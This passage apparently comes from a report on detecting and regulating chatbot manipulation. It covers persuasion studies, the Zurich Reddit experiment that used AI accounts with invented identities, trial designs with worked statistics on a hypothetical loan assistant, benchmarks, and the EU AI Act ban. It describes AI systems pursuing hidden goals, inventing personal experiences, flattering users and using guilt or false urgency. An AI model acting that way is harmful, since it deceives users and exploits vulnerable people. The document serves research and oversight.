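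The audit is easy to repeat with other products. An assessor can write "Thanks, I'll think about it" at the end of several hundred conversations with the loan assistant and a neutral remark at the end of as many others, then compare the replies. If new offers, deadlines or expressions of concern are more common after the goodbye, the system is responding to the user's wish to stop.

### Persuasion by argument

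A chatbot can also change minds by arguing well. In a study by Salvi and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, 900 Americans debated social and political questions online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people would move towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent, although the margin of error was wide. Without them, GPT-4 had no clear advantage. About three-quarters of those who debated GPT-4 guessed correctly that it was an AI.

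Hackenburg and colleagues found much less benefit from personal information in a far larger set of experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point to its effect. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims in a conversation and also tended to be less accurate.

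The larger study is the better guide to how chatbots affect the average user. It suggests that the main danger of a persuasive chatbot is that it makes confident claims faster than anyone can check them, rather than that it uses a secret psychological profile. Users can see the claims but cannot tell which are false. Average results also reveal little about a few susceptible people, whom the simulation by Williams and Carroll suggests a system could learn to find.

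In the same month, Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* that conversations with an AI arguing for a candidate shifted voters' preferences before elections in three countries. Among supporters of Donald Trump in the United States, an AI that favoured Kamala Harris shifted preferences by about four points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opposition voters was around ten points. The participants had agreed to join a study and paid attention to the conversations, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

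A chatbot's influence can be good for people. Costello and colleagues showed in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, for at least two months. The chatbot did this mainly by offering evidence against the particular reasons people gave. Assessors therefore can't identify manipulation from the size of a change in opinion alone. They also have to consider how the system produced the change, whether its claims were true and whether people could tell what it was trying to do.

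### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-controlled accounts to try to persuade people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted more than 1,700 comments and hid the use of AI from the forum's users, although its rules required AI-generated comments to be disclosed. Some accounts falsely claimed to be a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement, among other identities. For some replies, another language model first estimated the recipient's age, gender, location and political views from their earlier posts.

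The forum's users can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it ended, and the moderators made it public in April 2025.

The researchers argued that the risk of AI persuasion justified a test under real conditions and that asking for consent would have made the test meaningless. They also said that one of them had read each comment before it was posted. The moderators answered that people had come to the forum to debate other people and that nobody had the right to experiment on them without consent. They complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and follow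 the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

The argument that secrecy was necessary has some force, because people in a laboratory know they are being studied, but it is weaker for this experiment than for secret research in general. Only deception could have shown how much the concealment contributed, yet this design could not show it, because no group received the same comments with an honest label. The comparison with human comments is also doubtful, because human commenters did not choose their posts at random or write with the same effort. The researchers could also have tested whether AI can persuade strangers without using a false history of rape.

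The members of r/changemyview had asked for arguments, so the case helps separate argument from concealed purpose. They could read and answer every point the accounts made, but they could not take into account that the speaker had never had the experience it described, that it may have tailored the comment to their profile, or that a research team was counting the results. Those facts bear directly on how much weight to give a personal story. The influence meets Susser and colleagues' test for being hidden, because no member could easily have discovered those facts.

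Disclosure might not have made the comments less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues found in 2026 that labelling policy messages as AI-written did not reduce the messages' effect, and Cheng and colleagues cite this result as consistent with their own. A provider therefore cannot use a label as proof that the influence is gone. But a label would have allowed people to decline the conversation, which is a reason to require disclosure even where it does not weaken the influence.

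The loan assistant could argue for a loan openly by stating its commission, the full cost and why borrowing might suit this user better than waiting. If it wrote "I was behind on my rent last year and a small loan got me through", it would be inventing personal experience, as the Zurich accounts did. An assessor can search the transcripts for such sentences and does not need to check them against any record, because a chatbot cannot have had these experiences.

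## Measuring whether people are influenced without noticing

To find out whether a chatbot changed users' decisions and whether they noticed, an assessor can run an experiment with five steps, each of which can go wrong: choose a neutral system for comparison, randomly assign users to the chatbot or the neutral system, record what they do, ask them afterwards what they noticed, and follow up later.

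### Comparing two systems

The comparison system should do the same job without the suspected influence. The result is easiest to interpret if the two systems differ in only one feature. For the loan assistant with an undisclosed commission, the neutral version is the same offer with the line about the €25 restored. For the stress-timed offer, the neutral version is the same text shown at a random time.

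A chatbot that gives general advice may have no obvious neutral version to compare it with. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) avoided this problem by promoting a randomly chosen fifth of the books in a real catalogue, from which 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book. Readers who ignored the promotion would choose a promoted book about 20% of the time, whatever their tastes. The share was 22.4% when a search engine ranked those books higher and 61.2% when a chatbot was instructed to persuade readers. The budgeting app could copy this design by having the assistant favour a randomly chosen way of covering a shortfall for each user.

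The assessor should assign users rather than single messages to groups, because someone who has read the line about the commission will still know about it when the next offer leaves that line out. The analysis then has to include everyone in each group, even people who closed the app halfway.

What people do is better evidence than what they say they would do, particularly if something is at stake. Salvi and colleagues let participants keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups, so the chatbot changed which book people picked without making them value it less. A lender has even better data because it knows who took out a loan.

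### The arithmetic of the loan trial

Suppose that the trial after which staff deleted the commission line had 10,000 users in each group. In the first group, without the line, 6% borrowed, and in the second 4% (all figures in this trial are invented). The difference is

$$d=p_1-p_2=0.06-0.04=0.02$$

or two percentage points. Chance alone would make this number vary from one trial to the next, and the standard error measures by how much:

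$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.0564+0.0384}{10{,}000}}\approx0.0031$$

The standard error of the difference is about 0.31 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the difference, from about 1.4 to 2.6 points. Zero is far outside this interval, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

The company could have managed with fewer people. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). These choices give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of users in each group:

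$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{d^2}$$

To detect a difference of two percentage points, the company needs about 1,860 users per group. To detect 0.2 points, for example 4.2% against 4%, it needs about 154,000 per group, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. In an app with a million users, 0.2 points would mean 2,000 extra loans. A company that tests 2,000 people and reports "no significant difference" has not ruled out an influence of that size.

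In the large trial, 600 people borrowed without the commission line and 400 with it. The simplest reading is that about 200 of the 600 would not have borrowed if they had seen the line, but this assumes that deleting it deterred nobody. If the deletion lost 50 borrowers, it must have gained 250 others to produce the same totals. The trial also cannot identify the 200, because nobody received both versions at the same moment. The company therefore cannot single them out for compensation, and a borrower who complains can only point to a chance of about one in three that the deletion changed their decision. This matters legally because the AI Act's ban on manipulation refers to decisions people would not otherwise have taken.

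An average can also hide targeting. Suppose an influence works only on the 2% of users in serious financial difficulty, and raises their uptake from 4% to 20%. Overall uptake rises by 0.32 points, which a trial with 10,000 users per group would usually miss. Among the 200 or so vulnerable users in each group, the gap is 16 points with a standard error of about 3, so comparing them separately would almost certainly reveal the influence. The company should name such groups before it sees the results, because if it tries enough groups afterwards, it will find a difference in one of them by chance.

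### Asking people what they noticed

A direct question about influence can prompt people to say yes, so it is better to ask an open question first and more specific ones later. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* first asked participants to say in their own words what the assistant had been trying to achieve, and only then revealed its hidden aim.

Open questions miss people who noticed something but did not think it worth mentioning. Direct questions lead some people to report noticing things that were not there. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 29.5% of the control group reported seeing an AI label, although nobody had shown them one.

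A control group makes it possible to correct for such false memories. Let $r$ be the share who say they saw something that was there, and $f$ the share who say so when it was not. If people who missed it guess "yes" as often as the control group does, the share $s$ who really noticed follows from

$$r=s+(1-s)f,\quad\text{so}\quad s=\frac{r-f}{1-f}$$

Suppose that 40% of users who received the commission line say they remember it, but so do 30% of those who did not receive it (invented figures). If recipients who missed the line are also 30% likely to say they remember it, only about 14% of recipients noticed it. The disclosure is then much weaker than it would seem from the 40% alone.

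Salvi and colleagues instead asked participants whether they had perceived any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of each participant's named books that the system had promoted. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranks promoted books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
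| Chatbot lists them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Answers to the second question show whether people who reported bias were guessing. Among users of the persuasive chatbot who reported bias, 80% of the books they named were promoted. Among search users who reported bias, the figure was 24%, barely better than chance. The table also shows a trade-off between concealment and persuasion. The chatbot that hid its intentions persuaded fewer people, but still far more than the search engine did.

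Noticing an influence does not mean resisting it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), about 61% of participants correctly guessed that a shopping chatbot was steering them, and even they were more likely to buy the book it favoured. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Watchdog* that people can also resist more without reporting that they notice more. Of 150 people asked to flag manipulative messages during a conversation, 80% flagged none. Short warnings at the right moment reduced the share of the chatbot's slanted recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%, but reported noticing did not increase, so an assessor who measured only awareness would have concluded that the warnings failed.

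The assessor should ask the questions after the last decision that the trial records, because asking them earlier will change that decision. If the trial continues for months, the assessor can question only a random half of the users, then compare the two halves to check whether the questions affected what users did next.

### Following up

People may regret a choice once they learn what influenced it. Salvi and colleagues told participants which books the system had promoted, then offered them the dollar again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. Most people who had kept their book did so again, perhaps because they were happy with it or because people dislike reversing a decision they have just made. Asking again minutes later cannot show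 which explanation is right.

A loan needs a longer follow-up, because the cost emerges over a year of repayments. The fair comparison is between all 10,000 users in each group, not just the 600 borrowers in one and the 400 in the other, because the two offers may have attracted different kinds of people. If 90 people in the first group and 40 in the second miss a payment, the rates to compare are 0.9% and 0.4% of all users, not 15% and 10% of borrowers (invented figures). The lender's records are also more reliable than a survey, since people in financial trouble may be the first to delete the app.

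### Testing harmful influence without causing harm

An experiment on manipulation has to expose some people to it. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, used made-up decisions, excluded people whose health might make them vulnerable, and explained the best choices to participants afterwards. These precautions were right, but the first two removed the real stakes and the people most at risk. The results may therefore understate the danger to vulnerable users, or overstate it for people who would be more careful with their own money.

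Researchers can ask people to join a study of AI advice, tell them that they will learn its full purpose at the end, and let them withdraw their data. The Zurich team that ran its study on Reddit argued instead that asking for consent would spoil the test.

If a company already uses the suspect feature, a less harmful test is to switch it off for a random group and see whether their behaviour changes, which exposes nobody new. If the feature is new, the company should expose only as many people as it needs to detect the effect. The two-point effect would produce about 37 extra loans among 1,860 exposed users, compared with 200 among 10,000. The company could also let all exposed users cancel their loans free of charge, but it should not tell them this before they decide, because the offer would itself make borrowing more attractive.

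### How often models try and how often they succeed

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, measured attempts to manipulate people separately from the success of those attempts. It reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, divided imaginary money between two funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. They then talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, and answered again.

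In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone. The control group read a set of cards instead of using a chatbot.

A response counted as an attempt at manipulation if it contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of responses contained at least one of these tactics when the model had instructions to manipulate, and 8.8% still did without such instructions.

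Among people who were neutral or already leaned towards the model's side, one measure of success counted those who moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The percentages below were calculated from the published counts.

| Subject | Told to use tactics | Given only a hidden goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Finance | 49% | 42% | 17% |
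| Health | 59% | 50% | 58% |

On public policy, the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to, but this made it almost no more effective. In finance, the tactics may have helped a little, but most of the effect appeared without them. In health, the chatbot given only a goal did worse than the cards.

The cards also argued for one side, so the experiment measured how much a conversation adds to the influence of slanted reading material, not the full influence of a slanted chatbot. It also counted every change of mind as a success, even those caused by honest arguments. The cards probably explain some of the difference between the finance and health results, because those in the health experiment took the form of user reviews and were unusually persuasive.

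Two other experiments also found that recognisable tactics are poor predictors of influence. Sabour and colleagues gave 233 people a neutral assistant, one with a hidden goal, or one with a hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics. In emotional dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral assistant, 42.3% with the hidden goal alone, and 41.5% with the hidden goal and tactics. In financial decisions, both manipulative assistants caused such switches in about 60% of cases. The paper gives two figures for the neutral assistant in financial decisions, 28.3% and 35.8%, both well below 60%.

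Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, measured how much 1,035 people changed their beliefs after asking GPT-4o for everyday advice. They applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation to the conversations, and the scores did not correlate with the size of the changes. Language models' direct predictions of the changes did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but even a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation between people.

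An assessor who searches transcripts for appeals to guilt and urgency will therefore find some misconduct but learn little about its effect. Finding out what goal the system had is more useful. Such appeals still matter, because a company should not try to frighten its customers even if they ignore the attempt.

Results from one setting may not apply elsewhere. In the Google DeepMind experiments, 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries showed significant differences, and results on one topic did not predict results on the others well. A provider that has tested its model on American voters has therefore learned little about how the model influences European borrowers.

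### Automated tests and real conversations

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with rules for scoring the answers. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains prompts written to provoke six kinds of dark pattern, including flattery and favouring the developer's own products. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests six behaviours that support users' agency, such as asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user.

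Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, studied real use instead, with two outside co-authors. In *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs of disempowerment, by which they mean that people end up with false beliefs, value judgements that are not their own, or actions that conflict with their values.

| Study | Material | Scored by | Main result |
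|---|---|---|---|
| Kran and colleagues | 660 prompts, 14 models | Three language models | Dark patterns in 48% of answers |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | 3,000 prompts, 25 models | OpenAI's o3 | Average scores from 24% to 42%, depending on the behaviour |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million Claude conversations | Claude Opus 4.5 | Severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% |

The gap between 48% and 0.076% comes mostly from differences in the material tested and the definitions used. In one DarkBench prompt, a lonely person asks the chatbot to be a friend for a while, and a model that agrees can be marked as trying to retain the user. The 48% therefore does not estimate how often dark patterns occur in ordinary use. One of the six categories, harmful content, has little to do with hidden influence, since someone who requests an essay praising starvation diets knows what they asked for.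 The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are now of historical interest.

The "Avoid Value Manipulation" test in HumanAgencyBench is narrower than its name suggests. A simulated user has an odd priority, such as a love of palindromes, and must weigh it against an ordinary benefit such as money. A model loses points if it pushes the user towards the ordinary benefit, even openly, so a low score is better evidence of paternalism than of hidden influence. Anthropic's models scored lowest of any developer's on this test (25%), but highest overall across the benchmark's six behaviours, and they showed the fewest dark patterns in DarkBench. Sturgeon and colleagues sensibly warn against treating HumanAgencyBench scores as a ranking.

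Language models do most of the scoring, and they are least reliable on difficult cases. The judge in the Google DeepMind study scored about 95% of clear examples correctly, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a harder set. In DarkBench, agreement with humans about flattery was 0.27 for one judge and 0.73 for another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Human ratings are not a fully reliable standard either. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate some of the same answers. On a similar scale, o3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32.

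Both benchmarks score a single reply, but influence often builds over a conversation. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses longer exchanges with simulated users and draws its criteria from 26 other benchmarks. This is an improvement, although simulated users can distort the results. When the Google DeepMind researchers replaced people with a language model simulating them, the share of manipulative responses from the model with only a hidden goal rose from 8.8% to 22.3%.

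Studying real conversations avoids that problem. Sharma and colleagues used a small model to discard irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The potential was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software. In the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were being stalked or had a divine mission, or wrote messages for them to send to a partner word for word. At the 0.076% rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases.

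These figures describe the potential for harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot. Most of those who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret, and such influence goes unnoticed by the people it affects. By contrast, someone who asks for a ready-made message knows that they are handing over the task, though they may not know what they will lose by doing so.

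Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average, which supports the worry that training on ratings rewards the wrong behaviour, although those with signs that users regretted their actions received less approval than average. The share of problematic conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed.

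The study used a lenient test to validate the model's ratings. Over 95% of them reportedly fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a judge that always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. The study also examined conversations one at a time, so it could not follow a user over weeks, and the company was using its own model to assess its own product. To its credit, the company published its prompts, so other providers can repeat the analysis.

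### The Code of Practice and companies' own frameworks

The EU expects developers of the most advanced models to assess them for harmful manipulation. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how providers of general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, can meet their duties under the AI Act. In a statement on the *AI Act Documents* page, the experts who led the drafting say that the Code is voluntary and that its safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", such as OpenAI's o3 at the time.

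According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers that follow this chapter must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over AI; and cyberattacks. For each, the provider estimates how likely and how severe the harm is and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider reduces the risk and starts again. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that signatories have to write scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world.

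Leading developers also have their own frameworks, which list the dangers that would make them restrict a model or hold it back. They have disagreed about whether to include manipulation. Anthropic left persuasion out of its October 2024 policy because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework. It planned to rely instead on usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning, and on investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

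There is a reasonable case for leaving manipulation out of these frameworks, because they depend on thresholds and nobody has found a level of persuasive skill at which the harm suddenly becomes severe. Google DeepMind's finding that results differ by subject and country makes a single threshold harder to defend. But usage rules govern what customers do with a model, and manipulation can also come from the developer's own training. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, released later that April, involved no customer misuse, although a test for persuasion might have missed it too. All three companies signed the Code in 2025, so they have agreed to assess the risk in their most advanced models even if their frameworks omit it.

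None of this would cover the loan assistant directly. The budgeting company that owns it builds on someone else's model and is too small to fall under the chapter on systemic risk. The model's provider may have tested it thoroughly for manipulation before the company began training it on loan acceptances. Only the company can run the trial that would show what that training did.

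## Applying the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI

A company whose chatbot gets people to take loans they would otherwise have refused may be breaking the AI Act. Article 5(1)(a) bans some manipulative AI systems, and Article 5(1)(b) bans some that take advantage of people whose age, disability or social or economic circumstances make them vulnerable. Both bans apply only if significant harm has resulted or is reasonably likely, so a system can manipulate its users without breaching either.

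### How the ban changed between 2021 and 2024

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed banning AI systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" materially distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. This version would not have covered the loan assistant, because its users can read every message, nobody planned to time the offer to a user's stress, and losing money is neither a physical nor a psychological harm.

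The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then negotiated changes and reached a compromise in December 2023, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The table shows what changed. It relies mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which traces most of the changes to the Parliament's amendments.

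| Element | 2021 proposal | Final text | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Parliament |
| Intent | "In order to" distort behaviour | Objective or effect of distorting behaviour | Council and Parliament |
| Effect on the decision | Not specified | Appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision | Parliament |
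| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant, including financial | Parliament |
| Who suffers it | The person or someone else | Also groups of people | Parliament |
| Vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) | Age and disability | Also a specific social or economic situation | Council and Parliament |

The Council adopted its version in December 2022, before the Parliament had settled its position. That version already covered unintended effects and people's social or economic situation.

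The final ban covers more techniques and more kinds of harm than the 2021 proposal, but the harm must be more serious. Under the proposal, any likely physical or psychological harm would have been enough. The final text requires significant harm and an impaired decision, so it is less likely to apply to a company that causes its users mild distress.

During the negotiations, Franklin and colleagues also asked for the ban to mention preferences as well as behaviour, because each influences the other. Lawmakers did not add the word, so a feed that slowly changes what its users want comes under the ban only when the change affects what they do.

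### The five conditions

The Act does not define "subliminal", "manipulative", "deceptive" or "significant harm". Lawmakers explained some of their intentions in a recital, available on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page. The Commission gives its own interpretation in its 2025 *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (the prohibition guidelines). It published them on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect, and they have been available in all the EU's official languages since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

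The ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, which means that it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and leads them to one they would not otherwise have taken.
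4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group.
5. A plausible causal link connects the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

The Commission lists only the first four as conditions, but it also requires the causal link, so the Future of Privacy Forum counts that as a fifth. The Commission wants authorities to interpret all the bans in Article 5 narrowly, because violating them interferes most with other people's freedoms and carries the highest fines.

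The loan assistant's owner meets the first condition. It is a provider because it developed the assistant and offers it to the public, and a deployer because it uses the assistant in its business. The company behind the underlying language model has duties too. The European Commission expects providers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards against manipulation they can reasonably foresee and to forbid banned uses in their terms.

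### Which techniques count

The Commission defines subliminal techniques about as broadly as Bermúdez and colleagues do. A technique qualifies if people don't notice the influence, how it works or what it changes. The Commission's examples include flashed images and masked sounds, but also misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. Both the undisclosed commission and the stress-timed offer would count as subliminal.

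A court might not accept a broad definition of "subliminal". In recital 29, lawmakers describe subliminal components as stimuli "that persons cannot perceive", which fits a flashed image but not a readable loan offer. The Commission's preference for narrow interpretation also counts against a broad definition. An assessor should therefore check whether the technique is manipulative or deceptive before relying on the word "subliminal".

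The European Commission defines purposefully manipulative techniques as those designed to influence people, or objectively aimed at influencing them, in a way that undermines their autonomy. They typically exploit people's biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances. In one of the Commission's examples, which closely resembles the stress-timed offer, an advertising system secretly infers people's emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The Commission calls this manipulation, but it would be illegal under Article 5 only if the other conditions were also met.

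Telling users about the timing might not solve the problem because, according to recital 29, the ban includes techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. If the company explained that worried users accept more often, an authority would still have to ask whether users could act on that information at two in the morning.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam is a clear case. A chatbot that occasionally invents facts may not count as deceptive if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

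The version with the undisclosed commission is harder to classify because every sentence in the offer is true. The European Commission bases part of its interpretation on consumer law, under which the Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. A loan offer that looks like neutral budgeting help but hides a €25 commission could well mislead in this way. The open recommendation uses none of the three kinds of technique, so its assessment ends here.

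### What the loan trial can prove

Material distortion means more than a minor influence. According to the Commission, people make an informed decision when they understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Franklin and colleagues had proposed similar conditions, along with accurate information and freedom from manipulation.

The law also refers to a decision that people "would not have otherwise taken". In the invented loan trial, 600 of 10,000 users borrowed without the commission line and 400 of 10,000 borrowed with it. The trial cannot identify the people whose decision changed, but the difference implies that there were at least about 200 per 10,000 users.

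Let $p_1$ be the share who borrow without the line, $p_2$ the share who borrow with it, and $c$ the share of all users who would borrow only without it. Some other users might borrow only with the line, for instance because they trust a company that discloses its commission. The difference $p_1-p_2$ equals $c$ minus the share of those other users. Since that share cannot be negative, and since everyone counted in $c$ is also counted in $p_1$,

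$$p_1-p_2\le c\le p_1$$

In the trial, $c$ is therefore between 2% and 6%, or between 200 and 600 people out of 10,000. If the true difference were 1.4 points, the bottom of its 95% interval, the minimum would still be about 140 people. A company therefore cannot argue that nobody's decision changed just because the authority cannot name anyone whose decision did.

This is probably enough for the ban. The text mentions "a person or a group of persons". The European Commission does not require proof that behaviour has already changed if there is good evidence that the technique can change it. Authorities should normally consider an average member of the group the system targets, but they can consider particular individuals instead when the manipulation is highly personalised.

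An individual who wants compensation needs more. The chance that a randomly chosen borrower took the loan because of the missing line is $c/p_1$, which is at least

$$\frac{p_1-p_2}{p_1}$$

For the 600 borrowers, this minimum is one third. It exceeds one half only if the suspect version more than doubles the borrowing rate. In the earlier example of users in serious financial difficulty, the rate rose from 4% to 20%, so at least 80% of those who borrowed would not have borrowed otherwise. A court deciding whether the suspect version more likely than not caused someone to borrow could reject a typical borrower's claim and accept one from this group. Separate results for vulnerable users could therefore affect whether their claims succeed.

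The company could object that the average user is unaffected, since 94% of those who did not see the line still declined the loan. But under the Commission's account of consumer law, the average consumer is a legal benchmark, and authorities do not have to prove that a technique influenced any particular percentage of people. It may still be hard to convince a judge that a technique distorts the average user's behaviour if almost everyone resists it. The authority would have a stronger case if it defined the target group as the people the system selected to receive the offer.

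A larger gap in the evidence is that the trial shows whether the timing changes people's decisions, but not whether it impairs them. A lower interest rate would also increase borrowing without being manipulative. To test for impairment, an assessor could ask a random sample from each group what the loan costs in total, who earns money from it and what else they could do about the shortfall. If users who receive the stress-timed offer answer much less accurately than those who receive the same text at a random time, the timing has probably impaired their decision. Equally good answers would not prove that the decision was unimpaired, because people can know what a loan costs and still be too frightened to weigh it properly.

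### When harm is significant

The Commission asks authorities deciding whether harm is significant to consider its severity, context, cumulative effects, scale and intensity, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether the harm lasts or can be undone. It does not set a sum of money above which a loss becomes significant.

| Example in the prohibition guidelines | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
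| A wellness chatbot encourages excessive exercise without rest or water | Yes, even if unintended | Users could suffer a heart attack |
| A companion app makes users emotionally dependent | Yes, if the other conditions hold | It could lead to suicidal behaviour |
| A chatbot offers fraudulent products | Yes, if the other conditions hold | Users could lose a lot of money |
| A companion app uses human-like features to become more engaging | No, if it does not otherwise manipulate users | Serious harm or unhealthy dependency is not likely |
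| A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking | No | The discomfort is temporary and the benefit lasting |
| A music service infers users' moods and recommends songs to match | No, if it avoids too many depressing songs | Significant harm is not likely |

The smoking example shows how far the ban differs from the 2019 Guidelines. The chatbot influences people through techniques they do not notice, yet it is legal under Article 5 because it improves their health. An assessor who cares about human agency should still ask whether the users agreed to be influenced this way. In a language-learning example, the Commission treats subliminal techniques as acceptable partly because users know about them and freely consent.

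For the loan assistant, the €90 that a typical user pays to borrow €500 is probably not significant harm. The answer may differ for people who cannot repay. In the invented follow-up, 90 users in the group without the commission line missed a payment, compared with 40 in the other group. Omitting the line therefore led to 50 extra missed payments alongside 200 extra loans. If missed payments commonly lead to penalty fees, further borrowing or rent arrears, the company would struggle to argue that significant harm was unlikely.

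Recital 29 also covers harms that "may be accumulated over time", so an authority can consider a user's sixth loan together with the first five. A company that examines each loan separately could miss the accumulated harm.

To assess the causal link, the European Commission asks whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. Factors outside the company's control do not count against it. If a borrower misses a payment because their employer unexpectedly closes, the harm is not attributed to the loan assistant. This exclusion does not cover a borrower who was already overdrawn, because the stress-timed version used the overdraft to time its offer.

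The stress-timed offer therefore comes closest to a breach. It exploits a situation in which people reason badly, and it reaches those least able to afford a loan. An authority would still need evidence of serious consequences for some of them. With the undisclosed commission, it is easier to prove that a deliberate technique was used, since staff deleted the line on purpose, but harder to show a link to significant harm if most of the extra borrowers repay without difficulty.

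### The separate test for vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) replaces the first ban's requirement about technique with a requirement that the system exploit a vulnerability people have because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority does not have to prove that the system appreciably impaired their ability to make an informed decision, since lawmakers assumed that these people are already less able to protect themselves. The first ban's requirements of material distortion of behaviour, significant harm and a causal link still apply.

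The social or economic category matters most for the loan assistant. Recital 29 gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples. The Commission adds that temporary circumstances like unemployment or over-indebtedness may count. Loneliness does not count because anyone can experience it, but a system that exploits lonely people may still violate Article 5(1)(a).

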